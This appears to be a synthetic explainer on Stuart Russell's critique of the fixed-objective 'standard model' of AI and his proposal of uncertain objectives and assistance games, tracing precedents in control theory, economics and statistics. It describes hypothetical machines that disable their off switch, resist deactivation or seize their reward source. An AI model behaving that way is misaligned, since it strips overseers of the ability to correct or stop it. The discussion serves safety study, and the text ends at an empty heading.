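# The fixed-objective standard model of AI and the proposal to replace it with uncertainty about objectives

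## What is the standard model of AI, and what did Russell propose instead?

The standard model of artificial intelligence is Stuart Russell's name for the usual way of building an intelligent machine. People specify an objective, and the machine treats it as fixed and fully known and acts only to optimize it. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the lead author, with Peter Norvig, of an AI textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. The name comes from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that building machines this way is a mistake that matters more as they become more capable. He proposed instead to build machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. He argues that such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people correct it or switch it off.

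The critique and the proposal both use terms from decision theory. The example of a household robot that has to provide dinner for its owner is enough to introduce these terms.

### Agents, utilities and rewards

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. The term does not imply acting on someone else's behalf, and *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) applies it to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. The dinner robot perceives a kitchen through its cameras and acts by chopping, frying or phoning a pizzeria. Its objective is whatever its designers built it to optimize, which they may have specified as a goal to reach, a cost to minimize or a score to maximize (a cost is a score with the sign reversed).

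A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose the designers give a good home-cooked meal 10, a delivered pizza 7 and a burnt meal 0. The robot can cook, which works out four times in five, or order, which always works. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

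Here a is the action and o runs over its outcomes. Cooking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and ordering has 7, so the robot cooks. If the burnt meal is instead worth −10, because this owner cannot stand smoke, cooking drops to 6 and the robot orders. The kitchen and the robot's abilities are the same in both cases, so the robot chooses differently only because one number in its objective changed.

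In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses bets to explain the choice of utility over something easier to measure, such as money. A 20 percent chance of $10 is worth $2 on average and a 5 percent chance of $100 is worth $5, so a gambler who goes by averages takes the $100 bet. With large sums the same rule looks foolish, since the gambler would give up a certain $10 million for a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100, which is worth one dollar more on average. When Russell asked his graduate students what chance of the billion would make them give up the certain $10 million, they answered about 50 percent. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that people weigh bets by utility, an internal quantity that grows more slowly than money.

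In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if to maximize the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms, transitivity, requires that a person who prefers sausage pizza to plain, and plain to pineapple, also prefers sausage to pineapple. People can maximize expected utility without calculating it, as a cyclist without brakes does when he chooses to hit one wall at ten miles per hour rather than another at twenty. Russell therefore treats the theory as a description of rational behavior from the outside, which a machine can fit whether or not it stores a table of utilities.

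Making dinner takes many steps, and for such tasks engineers usually prefer a reward function, which scores each step. The machine tries to maximize the total over time. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for serving dinner counts as 8.1 after two steps and about 3.5 after ten. Adding up rewards this way assumes stationarity, which means that if two futures begin with the same event, the preference between them stays the same once that event has happened. Russell points out that rational agents need not satisfy this assumption and that it excludes people whose preferences change.

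Probabilities also change as evidence comes in. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. Suppose the robot starts with a prior of 0.2 that its owner has stopped eating meat. The owner then leaves a sausage pizza untouched, which would happen with probability 0.8 if the owner had stopped eating meat and 0.1 if not. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or two thirds, so the robot now thinks the owner has probably stopped eating meat.

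### Two machines built on the standard model

Russell gives two instances of the standard model, and the dinner robot could contain both. To collect the pizza itself, the robot needs a route planner like the one in a GPS device. The designers supply a map, a cost for each stretch of road (minutes, say) and the goal of reaching the pizzeria. The planner assumes that each move has one known result. It builds sequences of moves, adds up their costs and returns the sequence that reaches the goal with the lowest total cost. If the main road takes 4 + 5 = 9 minutes and the park takes 3 + 7 = 10, it returns the main road. It does this even if the owner detests the main road, because the cost function contains only minutes.

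Cooking is less predictable, since ovens run hot and onions vary. Here the designers might use reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from experience which behavior leads to reward. They supply a reward function and a discount factor. The machine tries actions in a real or simulated kitchen and learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. It looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

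A reinforcement learner "knows" its objective only in the sense that nothing in its design lets it treat the reward as a possibly mistaken account of what its owner wants. Training starts with no information about which actions earn reward, and Russell remarks in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview, that many common reinforcement learners hold no representation of the objective at all. The training process hands out rewards and the machine adjusts to them. In both the planner and the learner, the owner's wishes enter once, when an engineer writes the function, so an owner who looks miserable at dinner changes neither the costs nor the rewards.

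Russell notes that in the 1980s AI researchers accepted that machines must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective. That assumption is reasonable for chess but much less so for recommending a medical treatment, where the patient, the family, the doctors, the insurer and the taxpayer all have preferences that nobody has told the machine.

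### A definition moved from people to machines

Russell traces the standard model to a definition of intelligence. He writes in *Human Compatible* that, after two thousand years of thought, people arrived at the view that humans are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. Machines have no objectives of their own, so, as Russell puts it, "we feed objectives into them, and off they go."

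Russell accepts this definition of intelligence for people, who naturally pursue their own objectives. But under the same definition, a machine is intelligent if it succeeds at whatever objective it has, whether or not that benefits anyone. Russell therefore changes "intelligent" to "beneficial" and "their objectives" to "our objectives", so that machines are beneficial to the extent that their actions "can be expected to achieve our ..."

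With this change, the machine has to pursue objectives that are in us, so it cannot find them in its own code and will be uncertain about them. Russell describes the change as a move from a "unary" idea of AI, a machine and its objective, to a "binary" one, a machine coupled to the people it serves. He keeps the standard model as an extreme special case, suitable where people can completely and correctly specify everything relevant within the machine's reach. The pizzeria route may come close to meeting this condition.

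### The three principles

*Human Compatible* turns the new definition into three principles:

1. A machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, it does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from their behavior.

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compares Russell's three principles to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The two sets are similar mostly in number. Asimov's laws are commands for a fictional robot to obey, whereas Russell wrote his principles for the people who design machines. Asimov's third law also tells the robot to protect its own existence, which Russell considers unnecessary. He told 80,000 Hours that a robot that is useful to people already has a reason to stay in working order, but only as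 long as doing so is good for them. He added that his principles do not call for a machine that does everything for people. People care about their own competence and autonomy, so a good machine might decline to tie someone's shoelaces, as a parent eventually does.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a ranking of whole courses that the world might take, and of gambles between them. His technical phrase is preferences "among lotteries over complete futures." He imagines you watching two films, each showing a life you might lead in enough detail to amount to living it. You could then say which you prefer, or that you are indifferent. Russell finds it reasonable to suppose that adults have roughly consistent preferences in this sense, though he concedes that nobody acts on them perfectly. The rankings can cover other people's lives as well as one's own, and an altruist's give other people's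 well-being a large weight, so a machine that serves human preferences does not necessarily promote selfishness.

A machine cannot fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, however intelligent it is. Suppose a robot's owner prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza the robot serves, the owner would prefer another. But if the owner also prefers any pizza to none, the robot can satisfy that preference by serving one of the three. According to Russell, avoiding disaster requires even less, only that adults can recognize a catastrophic future once someone describes it clearly to them.

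Russell uses "behavior" just as broadly, to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artifacts and social structures. For the dinner robot, "no olives" would be a command, and leaving the pizza in its box would be inaction. A worn cookbook that falls open at the curries is an artifact from which the robot can learn something about its owner's preferences before the owner says anything. The robot can also get a general prior about what humans want from novels and other books, then narrow it down for the person in front of it. All of this evidence about preferences can be misleading. For example, someone pressing buttons at a cash machine is probably withdrawing money, but might be an actor in a film.

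Much of this evidence arrives while the machine is working. Russell calls this flow of preference information at "run-time" the main difference between his model and the standard one. The dinner robot's 0.2 became two thirds during dinner, after its designers had finished their work. Russell and his colleagues formalized the idea as assistance games, in which a human knows the reward function and a robot must maximize it without knowing it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still uses this formulation, building its own version of the game on the same three principles.

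### Common, dangerous, and in need of this remedy

Russell makes three claims about the standard model, often together. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), a magazine article drawn from the book, he writes that the standard model "requires machines to pursue a fixed objective specified by humans", which describes how engineers work. He also writes that "the standard model is the failure mode", which is a claim about risk, and that it "must be replaced", which is advice. A reader could accept any one of these claims and still doubt the next.

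People commonly build AI systems with fixed objectives. The planner and the learner above are textbook cases, and Russell finds the same pattern in several neighboring disciplines. One exception, according to a comment under *Book review*, a discussion of *Human Compatible* on the forum LessWrong, is human-robot interaction, where researchers had already grappled with how hard it is to write down objectives.

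GPS devices have had fixed objectives for decades and do little harm. In Russell's argument, a fixed objective becomes dangerous when the machine is capable, the objective leaves out something people care about, and the machine has enough freedom for that omission to cause harm. He made a similar point in October 2026, in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, he said that the standard model had worked well in the laboratory, where a robot might only drive to the elevator or greet a visitor, and people could foresee most of the consequences. Problems arise when a system can do far more and acts in the real world.

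Someone who accepts the danger might prefer a remedy other than objective uncertainty, such as keeping machines narrow, or writing better objectives and watching the results closely. Russell argues that nobody will ever get the objectives completely right. In the same interview he said he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he calls unattainable. His own proposal is meant to work without machines having that knowledge.

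Russell's proposal requires the machine to learn something true about human preferences, and outside opinion in 2020 was favorable but careful on this point. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that deep learning could achieve what Russell wanted, given more research. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, credited Russell's group with clarifying the problem and helping to specify the behavior to aim at, but not with solving it. Russell's own claims also vary in strength. In *Human Compatible*, uncertain machines "will necessarily defer to humans", while the formal result he cites in 2022 is that such a machine has a "nonnegative incentive" to let itself be switched off. That incentive could be zero, in which case the machine would have no reason of its own to allow the shutdown.

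## Do economics, control theory, operations research and statistics also assume a fixed objective?

Russell blames other fields as well as AI for the standard model. He argues that control theorists minimize a cost, operations researchers maximize a reward, statisticians minimize an expected loss, and economists maximize utility, profit or welfare. In a 2015 answer for Edge, a website of essays by scientists, he wrote that AI had followed other disciplines "in treating the utility function as exogenously specified", meaning that it comes from outside the calculation. If the results are bad, people can then say the decisions were excellent and only the utility function was wrong.

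Textbook problems in the four fields mostly assume a fixed objective, as Russell says. But all four fields have work on what to do when nobody knows the objective, and some of it is decades older than his proposal.

### Control theory and operations research

Control theorists study how to steer a physical system, such as an aircraft, by continual correction. Their best-known optimization problem is linear-quadratic control, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman set out in one of the 1960 papers that *Kalman 1960* describes. The state x records how far the system is from where it should be, and the control u is what the controller does about it. The state changes according to dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and the controller picks u to minimize

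J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The matrix Q sets the penalty for being off target, and R sets the penalty for effort. In the simplest case, x and u are single numbers. Let x be a car's distance from the middle of its lane and u its sideways speed, so that dx/dt = u, and let the cost be ∫ (qx² + ru²) dt. The best rule is then u = −√(q/r) · x. With q = 4 and r = 1, a car one meter off center moves back at two meters per second. If the engineer raises r to 4, it moves back at one meter per second. The engineer has to choose q and r because they can't be derived from physics.

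Engineers knew that this was a weak point. In a 1965 report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler wrote that the theory requires engineers to define optimality mathematically, which they can do only imperfectly. Some designers, they reported, kept changing the weights until the system behaved well in their judgment. Russell's description therefore fits the controller, which takes the cost function as given, better than it fits the engineer, who keeps revising it.

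In operations research, which grew out of military planning, the explicit objective was an innovation. In 1946 the mathematician George Dantzig was asked to mechanize the US Air Force's planning of deployment, training and supply. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalled that his first model had no objective function because planners had no practical way to use one. For example, there are 70! ways to assign 70 men to 70 jobs, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰ and too many to compare. People in authority issued ground rules instead. In mid-1947 Dantzig replaced the rules with a linear objective, and that summer he proposed the simplex method for finding the best plan. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Dantzig, counts the use of a linear objective among his main achievements in modeling but cautions against crediting him with the concept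 of an objective function.

The resulting problem, a linear program, is to maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The vector x is the plan, A and b describe the limits on resources, and c holds the value of each unit of each activity. Suppose a pizzeria has 40 balls of dough and 60 minutes of work for the evening. A plain pizza takes one minute and earns $4, and a sausage pizza takes two minutes and earns $4.10. If x is the number of plain pizzas and y the number of sausage pizzas, the program is:

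maximize 4x + 4.10y subject to x + y ≤ 40, x + 2y ≤ 60, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

A linear program like this one always has a best plan at a corner of the region that the limits allow. Apart from making nothing, there are three corners to compare:

| Plan | Earnings if a sausage pizza earns $4.10 | Earnings if it earns $3.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 plain, 0 sausage | $160 | $160 |
| 20 plain, 20 sausage | $162 | $158 |
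| 0 plain, 30 sausage | $123 | $117 |

At $4.10 the best plan is twenty plain and twenty sausage pizzas. At $3.90 it is forty plain pizzas, so a 20-cent change in one coefficient eliminates sausage pizza. The plan stays at twenty of each for any figure between $4 and $8, so a manager who tries several figures in that range might conclude that the number hardly matters. If the true figure is $4.10 and the manager enters $3.90, the pizzeria loses only $2. The change may matter much more to regular customers who want sausage pizza, but the objective doesn't account for them.

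When Dantzig first presented linear programming to a large audience of economists and statisticians, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. John von Neumann answered on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method only if their application satisfied its axioms. That is reasonable advice about a mathematical tool, and it leaves the user to check whether the problem, including its objective, is the right one.

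### Statistics and economics

In statistics the objective usually takes the form of a loss. Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, defined it as what the statistician suffers from making a particular decision when a particular distribution is the true one. A decision rule δ turns the data X into a decision, and its risk is the expected loss when the true state of the world is θ:

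R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(X)) | θ]

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) uses as an example the simplest loss function, which is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. Suppose a test leaves a 10 percent chance that a patient has an infection. With this loss function, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.1 and treating has an expected loss of 0.9, so the doctor should send the patient home. If a missed infection is 20 times as bad as needless treatment, the expected loss of sending the patient home rises to 2, so the doctor should treat.

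The test result doesn't determine which loss is right. The economist Charles Manski treats the decision maker's objective as a "primitive", something that person brings to the problem. Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, adds that, as far as he is aware, Wald did not address how to formalize such an objective in practice. The theory has several ways to handle ignorance about the state of the world, all of which take the objective as given. One is minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest.

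Wald dealt with an unknown objective in his work on economics. A consumer's standard problem is to choose quantities q that maximize utility u(q) while spending a budget e at prices p, so that pᵀq = e. In the late 1930s Wald wanted to measure how much more a family would have to spend, after prices changed, to be as well off as before. That depends on the family's utility function, which nobody can observe. *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005) explains that Wald assumed the function was roughly quadratic and then derived the answer from surveys of family budgets, which show how purchases change with total spending. Official statisticians kept their simpler price indexes, perhaps because Wald's method needs more data and a rather restrictive assumption about utility.

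Economists also study firms, which choose an output y to maximize profit, py − C(y), where p is the price and C is the cost of production. A social planner maximizes a welfare function such as Σ αᵢuᵢ, which adds up people's utilities with a weight α for each person. Russell groups all three problems together, but their objectives come from different sources. Consumers have their own utility functions, so an economist who writes down the wrong one makes a bad prediction but doesn't change what the consumer buys. Profit and welfare are more like a machine's objective, because owners can set profit as a goal for managers and somebody has to choose the welfare weights.

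Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who worked with Russell, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, explain why those weights are a problem. In theory, trade in perfect and complete markets maximizes a welfare function that weights people by what they own at the start, so someone who begins with little has little weight. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), they add that people's assessments of their own utility are never enough to produce a coherent welfare function, and that society also has to decide collectively what to value.

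### Working backward to the objective

The car in its lane shows how one might recover an objective from behavior. Someone who sees it return at two meters per second for each meter off center can work out that q/r = 4. But q = 4 with r = 1 produces the same driving as q = 8 with r = 2, so the behavior fits many cost functions. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the general problem of finding every performance index for which a given control law is optimal.

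Obermayer and Muckler took up this inverse problem a year later to study people. They used published mathematical models of human operators doing tasks such as tracking a moving signal, and calculated what the operators would have to be minimizing for their behavior to be optimal. The data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that operators optimize something. They also pointed out that the question is trivial without restrictions, since even an unstable controller is optimal under some loss function. Economists have a similar technique, structural estimation, in which they assume a person is solving a sequential decision problem and estimate the costs and rewards that best explain the person's choices. Russell acknowledged in his Edge answer that inverse reinforcement learning is related to structural estimation.

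Decision analysts asked people about their preferences more directly. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's work on multi-attribute utility theory, from the 1970s, showed how to break a utility function into parts. For example, an analyst might add up separate utilities for a vacation's price, weather and accommodation instead of asking about every possible vacation. Eliciting utilities is still laborious. In one application to prenatal testing, five attributes gave 108 possible outcomes, or 66 after the analysts removed the unlikely ones. They could elicit utilities for about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take more than six hours, and people answer less consistently as they tire.

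Contract theorists assumed that complete specification was usually unattainable. In a principal-agent problem, one party, such as an employer, wants another to act in the first party's interest. The ideal is a complete contract, which would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The parties probably did not mean this seemingly complete contract to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

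Economists have several explanations for such gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in AI for most of them. People cannot foresee every contingency, and writing terms for those they do foresee is costly. People cannot describe or verify some things that matter, much as engineers cannot yet build some rewards into a learning system. Sometimes people leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Human contracts work anyway because law and custom supply the missing terms, and the two researchers propose research on machines that could fill gaps in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign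 each the right reward.

### Unknown utilities inside AI

AI researchers were also working on unknown utilities well before 2014. In *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, a 1997 conference paper that went online in 2013, Ha and Haddawy (2013) looked for plans a system could reject while knowing only part of the user's utility function. They noted that AI researchers had worked much more on eliciting probabilities than utilities, although utilities may differ with every new problem.

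Chajewska and Koller (2013) went further in *Utilities as Random Variables*, a paper from 2000, and gave the utility function itself a probability distribution. They assumed that a population contains several groups whose members have similar preferences, and learned the groups from a database of partly completed utility interviews, including real ones from prenatal diagnosis. Using these groups as a prior, a system could estimate a new patient's utilities from far fewer questions.

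Craig Boutilier then made the questioning part of the decision problem. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a sequential problem in which the decision maker cannot see the full state. Here the hidden part is the user's utility function u. The system has a probability density P over possible utility functions, and the expected utility of a decision d averages over both its outcomes s and the utility functions:

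EU(d, P) = ∫ Σₛ Pr(s | d) · u(s) · P(u) du

At each step the system can ask a question, which reduces the total value somewhat, or make a decision, which ends the process. Suppose it assigns a 70 percent probability to a customer eating meat. A sausage pizza is worth 1 to a meat eater and 0 to a vegetarian, and a plain one is worth 0.6 to either. If the system doesn't ask, its best choice is sausage, with an expected value of 0.7. If it asks first and gets a truthful answer, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, so the question is worth asking if it reduces the total value by less than 0.18. Boutilier also showed why a system should plan several questions ahead: sometimes no single answer would change the decision but two together would. A system that evaluates questions one at a time would never ask either.

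*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) extended elicitation to reward functions in sequential tasks, using regret as its criterion. Alan Fern and colleagues modeled an assistant that helps a person whose goal it cannot observe.

### Is "standard model" a fair name?

One reviewer of *Human Compatible* doubted that the model was standard, since few people seemed to be defending it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI researchers had never decided that people should write down their goals with certainty, but that nearly all their algorithms, from search and logic to deep learning, assume some specification of the goal. Shah thought this justified the name. The only exception Shah knew of was human-robot interaction.

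The same defense works for the other disciplines. The simplex method cannot start without the objective coefficients c, and a linear-quadratic controller needs the weighting matrices Q and R. Researchers who studied unknown utilities also described the subject as neglected. Chajewska and Koller wrote that decision theory did not traditionally include uncertainty over utility functions, and Boutilier wrote that researchers had explored optimal elicitation very little. Researchers often stress the novelty of their own work, but these statements agree with Russell's critique and predate it by more than a decade.

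The name is unfair if it suggests that people in these fields thought objectives were easy to know. Control engineers retuned their weights, and decision analysts interviewed patients for hours. In their methods, people usually settle on an objective first, by whatever means, and the optimizer then treats it as fixed. Boutilier's system is an exception because the system itself determines when it has enough information to act, but it stops learning once it has acted.

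So Russell did not invent the idea of a probability distribution over utility functions, and in 1998 he had already proposed learning rewards from behavior. One new element was that an assistance game makes the person a player with a reason to teach the machine, whereas the hidden-goal model treats the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that efficiently making a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A person who wants the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. They also distinguish their game from the principal-agent problem, in which the employee has his own desires. The robot has none, and in their account it goes wrong only because it lacks information about what the human wants.

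Russell also had a different purpose from Boutilier, Chajewska and Koller, who wanted to make good recommendations without tiring the user with questions. He wanted a machine to have a reason to accept correction, and he proposed uncertainty about objectives as a foundation for AI in general. He has called its earlier neglect a huge blind spot. The reviewer of *Human Compatible* disagreed, arguing that such uncertainty would add complexity to existing systems without a clear benefit, so most researchers had been right to put it off.

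## How did the critique develop between 2014 and 2019?

The worry behind Russell's critique long predates 2014. That year he was asking AI researchers to build machines whose utility functions matched human values. By the middle of 2016 he was arguing that a machine should be unsure what those values are, and that this uncertainty would remove its reason to disable its off switch.

### The worry before Russell

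The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a December 1959 lecture, he attacked the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them and so must always remain under human control. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he cited checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

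Wiener worried most about speed, because people who are able to stop a machine may not understand what it is doing until stopping it no longer helps. If a bottle factory runs on a program that maximizes production, the owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation.

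Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell quoted this sentence in talks and articles for years. It applies to machines that people cannot stop in time, so one can respond either by getting the purpose right or by making sure that people can still intervene. In 2014 Russell was mainly concerned with the purpose, but his later argument was largely about intervention. Wiener was not hopeful about intervention. He thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters.

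Other writers had added to the worry before Russell took it up. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, from 2007, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that a machine with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. In a 2011 paper on learning values, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that have a probability distribution over possible utility functions and update it as they gather evidence. So uncertainty about objectives had already appeared in writing about AI risk, as well as in the work on preference elicitation by Boutilier and others.

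### Changing the goals of the field

The 1995 first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which came to no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls that by 2013 he thought that question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. Most of the people who took it seriously were still outside AI research.

In November 2014 Stuart Russell commented in an Edge discussion about "the myth of AI". He thought many other contributors were answering weak arguments, such as the fear that machines will become conscious and turn evil, and ignoring stronger ones from Omohundro and Bostrom. He wrote that the main concern was a machine that makes very good decisions, where "good" means high expected utility under a function that a human designer has presumably supplied. That function may not match human values, and a capable machine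 will protect itself and gather resources to maximize it. He added that optimizers often push whatever the function omits to extreme values.

His remedy was to "change the goals of the field itself", from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as an ordinary part of their work. The short comment does not propose that a machine should be uncertain about its utility function.

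Russell added the proposal to make machines uncertain about their objectives in his 2015 answer for Edge, near the end of a list of reasons for optimism. He suggested that designers could give a machine very broad priors over human values and make it risk-averse. Before doing anything serious, the machine would talk with people at length and study their literature and history to find out what they want.

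The dinner robot illustrates each part of this suggestion. Suppose it is deciding whether to throw out a chipped bowl to make room in a cupboard. It assigns a 95 percent probability to the bowl being junk, in which case the extra space is worth 1, and 5 percent to its being an heirloom, in which case the loss is 10. The expected utility of throwing it out is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so a robot that cannot ask anyone throws it out despite its uncertainty. If the designers make the robot risk-averse by tripling the weight of losses, the figure becomes 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, and it keeps the bowl. But if the robot can ask the owner without losing any utility, it does not need to be risk-averse. It asks, throws the bowl out only if it is junk, and has an expected utility of 0.95. Russell's later argument depends on the machine being able to ask and no longer includes risk aversion.

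Russell also listed broad priors and risk aversion under the heading "value alignment" in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, the slides for a talk hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The slides are undated but cite an article from 2014. In them, he used "cooperative IRL" (inverse reinforcement learning) to mean learning rewards for several agents such that, when each agent does the best it can given what the others do, the result is best for humans. He did not yet use the name for assistance games.

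In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and was the first to sign it. The letter was based on a longer research agenda, which Russell, Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) after the letter had gathered nearly 7,000 signatures. Dewey had written about learning values in 2011. Much of the agenda deals with nearer concerns such as jobs, liability law and software bugs.

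For the longer term, the agenda put two of Russell's later themes under separate headings. Under "validity" the three researchers asked how to ensure that a system that meets its specification also does what people want. They thought it might be impractical to write down human preferences for broad domains, and suggested systems that learn values at run time, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning. Under "control" they asked whether people could still fix a system they had built wrongly. A machine with a task would tend to avoid deactivation, so researchers might look for utility functions or decision processes without this tendency. The agenda did not suggest that a machine's uncertainty about values could give it a reason to accept shutdown.

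*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Quanta Magazine's spring 2015 interview with Russell, shows that he was still thinking largely about getting the values right. "I think we will have to build in these value functions," he said, because a household robot that lacked some obvious part of human values might cook the cat when the fridge was empty. He asked whether one could prove that a machine would never overwrite the goals people had originally given it. Such a proof would be welcome if those goals were correct, but if they were slightly wrong, it would guarantee that the machine kept the mistake. Russell also wondered whether more intelligent machines would need better and better value functions, and said he did not know.

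### The insight on the Paris metro

In interviews after *Human Compatible* came out, Russell traced his proposal to a metro ride in Paris. He told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that he was on sabbatical in 2014 and on his way to a choir rehearsal. He was learning his part in Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* through headphones when it struck him that the purpose of AI was, in some sense, "the aggregate quality of human experience". That left the question of how a machine would know what that quality was.

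In this account, Russell found the answer a few months later, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry. While talking to Bostrom about inverse reinforcement learning, he realized that machines uncertain about what people prefer could use it to learn more.

Other accounts of the metro ride are shorter. *AI and Uncertainty*, which draws on a 2022 interview, already includes uncertainty in the idea Russell had on the ride. He says there that a key part of the insight was that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent. De Quetteville's newspaper interview, *Will AI rule the world?*, dates the ride only to "nearly 10 years ago". In it, Russell recalls realizing that AI doesn't know what the quality of human experience is, and says he then "tucked it away".

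The place and year fit the biography in O'Reilly's *Stuart Russell*, which lists a visiting chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014. The order of events is harder to check. His publications from that time fit a gradual development better than a sudden insight, since the November 2014 comment does not mention uncertain objectives and the 2015 answer covers them in one sentence. He may still have had the whole idea in 2014 and taken two years to see how much depended on it.

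### From learning values to staying uncertain

Russell published an early version of his three principles in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016). The second principle was that the machine is initially uncertain. Russell called it crucial and wrote that "in a way it sidesteps Wiener's problem". People don't have to be certain that they chose the right final purpose if they never give the machine one.

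The article also connects two problems that the 2015 agenda had kept apart. A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. A robot that is uncertain about human values accounts for the chance that it is about to do something people would hate. It expects a person to press the switch to prevent that, which is also the robot's aim, so it benefits from leaving the switch alone. Russell derived this incentive "directly from its uncertainty about human values". He and his colleagues worked out the mathematics in a 2016 paper on assistance games and a 2017 paper on the off switch.

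"Sidesteps" slightly overstates it, because designers still have to give the machine a prior and a way of interpreting what people do, and they can get either wrong. Russell admitted in the same article that people are irrational and weak-willed, so their actions don't always reflect their values. But evidence can sometimes correct an error in a prior, which it cannot do for a fixed objective.

Russell (2017) then explained why AI researchers had paid so little attention to uncertain objectives. According to his January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, the uncertainty makes no difference in a standard decision problem, because a machine that will never learn more about its objective can just maximize the average over the possible objectives. The uncertainty matters once the machine's surroundings contain evidence about the objective, such as human actions it can observe.

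He also revised his view of rewards in the same slides. In 2015 he had described wireheading, in which a machine seizes control of whatever produces its reward, as a serious problem for machines that act in the real world. Preventing it would require proving that the machine would never tamper with the source of its reward. In 2017 he argued instead that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning is wrong because it treats the reward signal as the reward itself. In his view, the signal is a human action that gives the machine information about the true reward.

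Suppose the dinner robot's owner presses a green button after a good meal. A standard learner that maximizes button presses would benefit from pressing the button itself. A machine that treats the presses as evidence of what its owner likes would gain nothing by doing so, because its own presses aren't evidence of what the owner likes. It would also lose a source of information.

### The Berkeley center and the book

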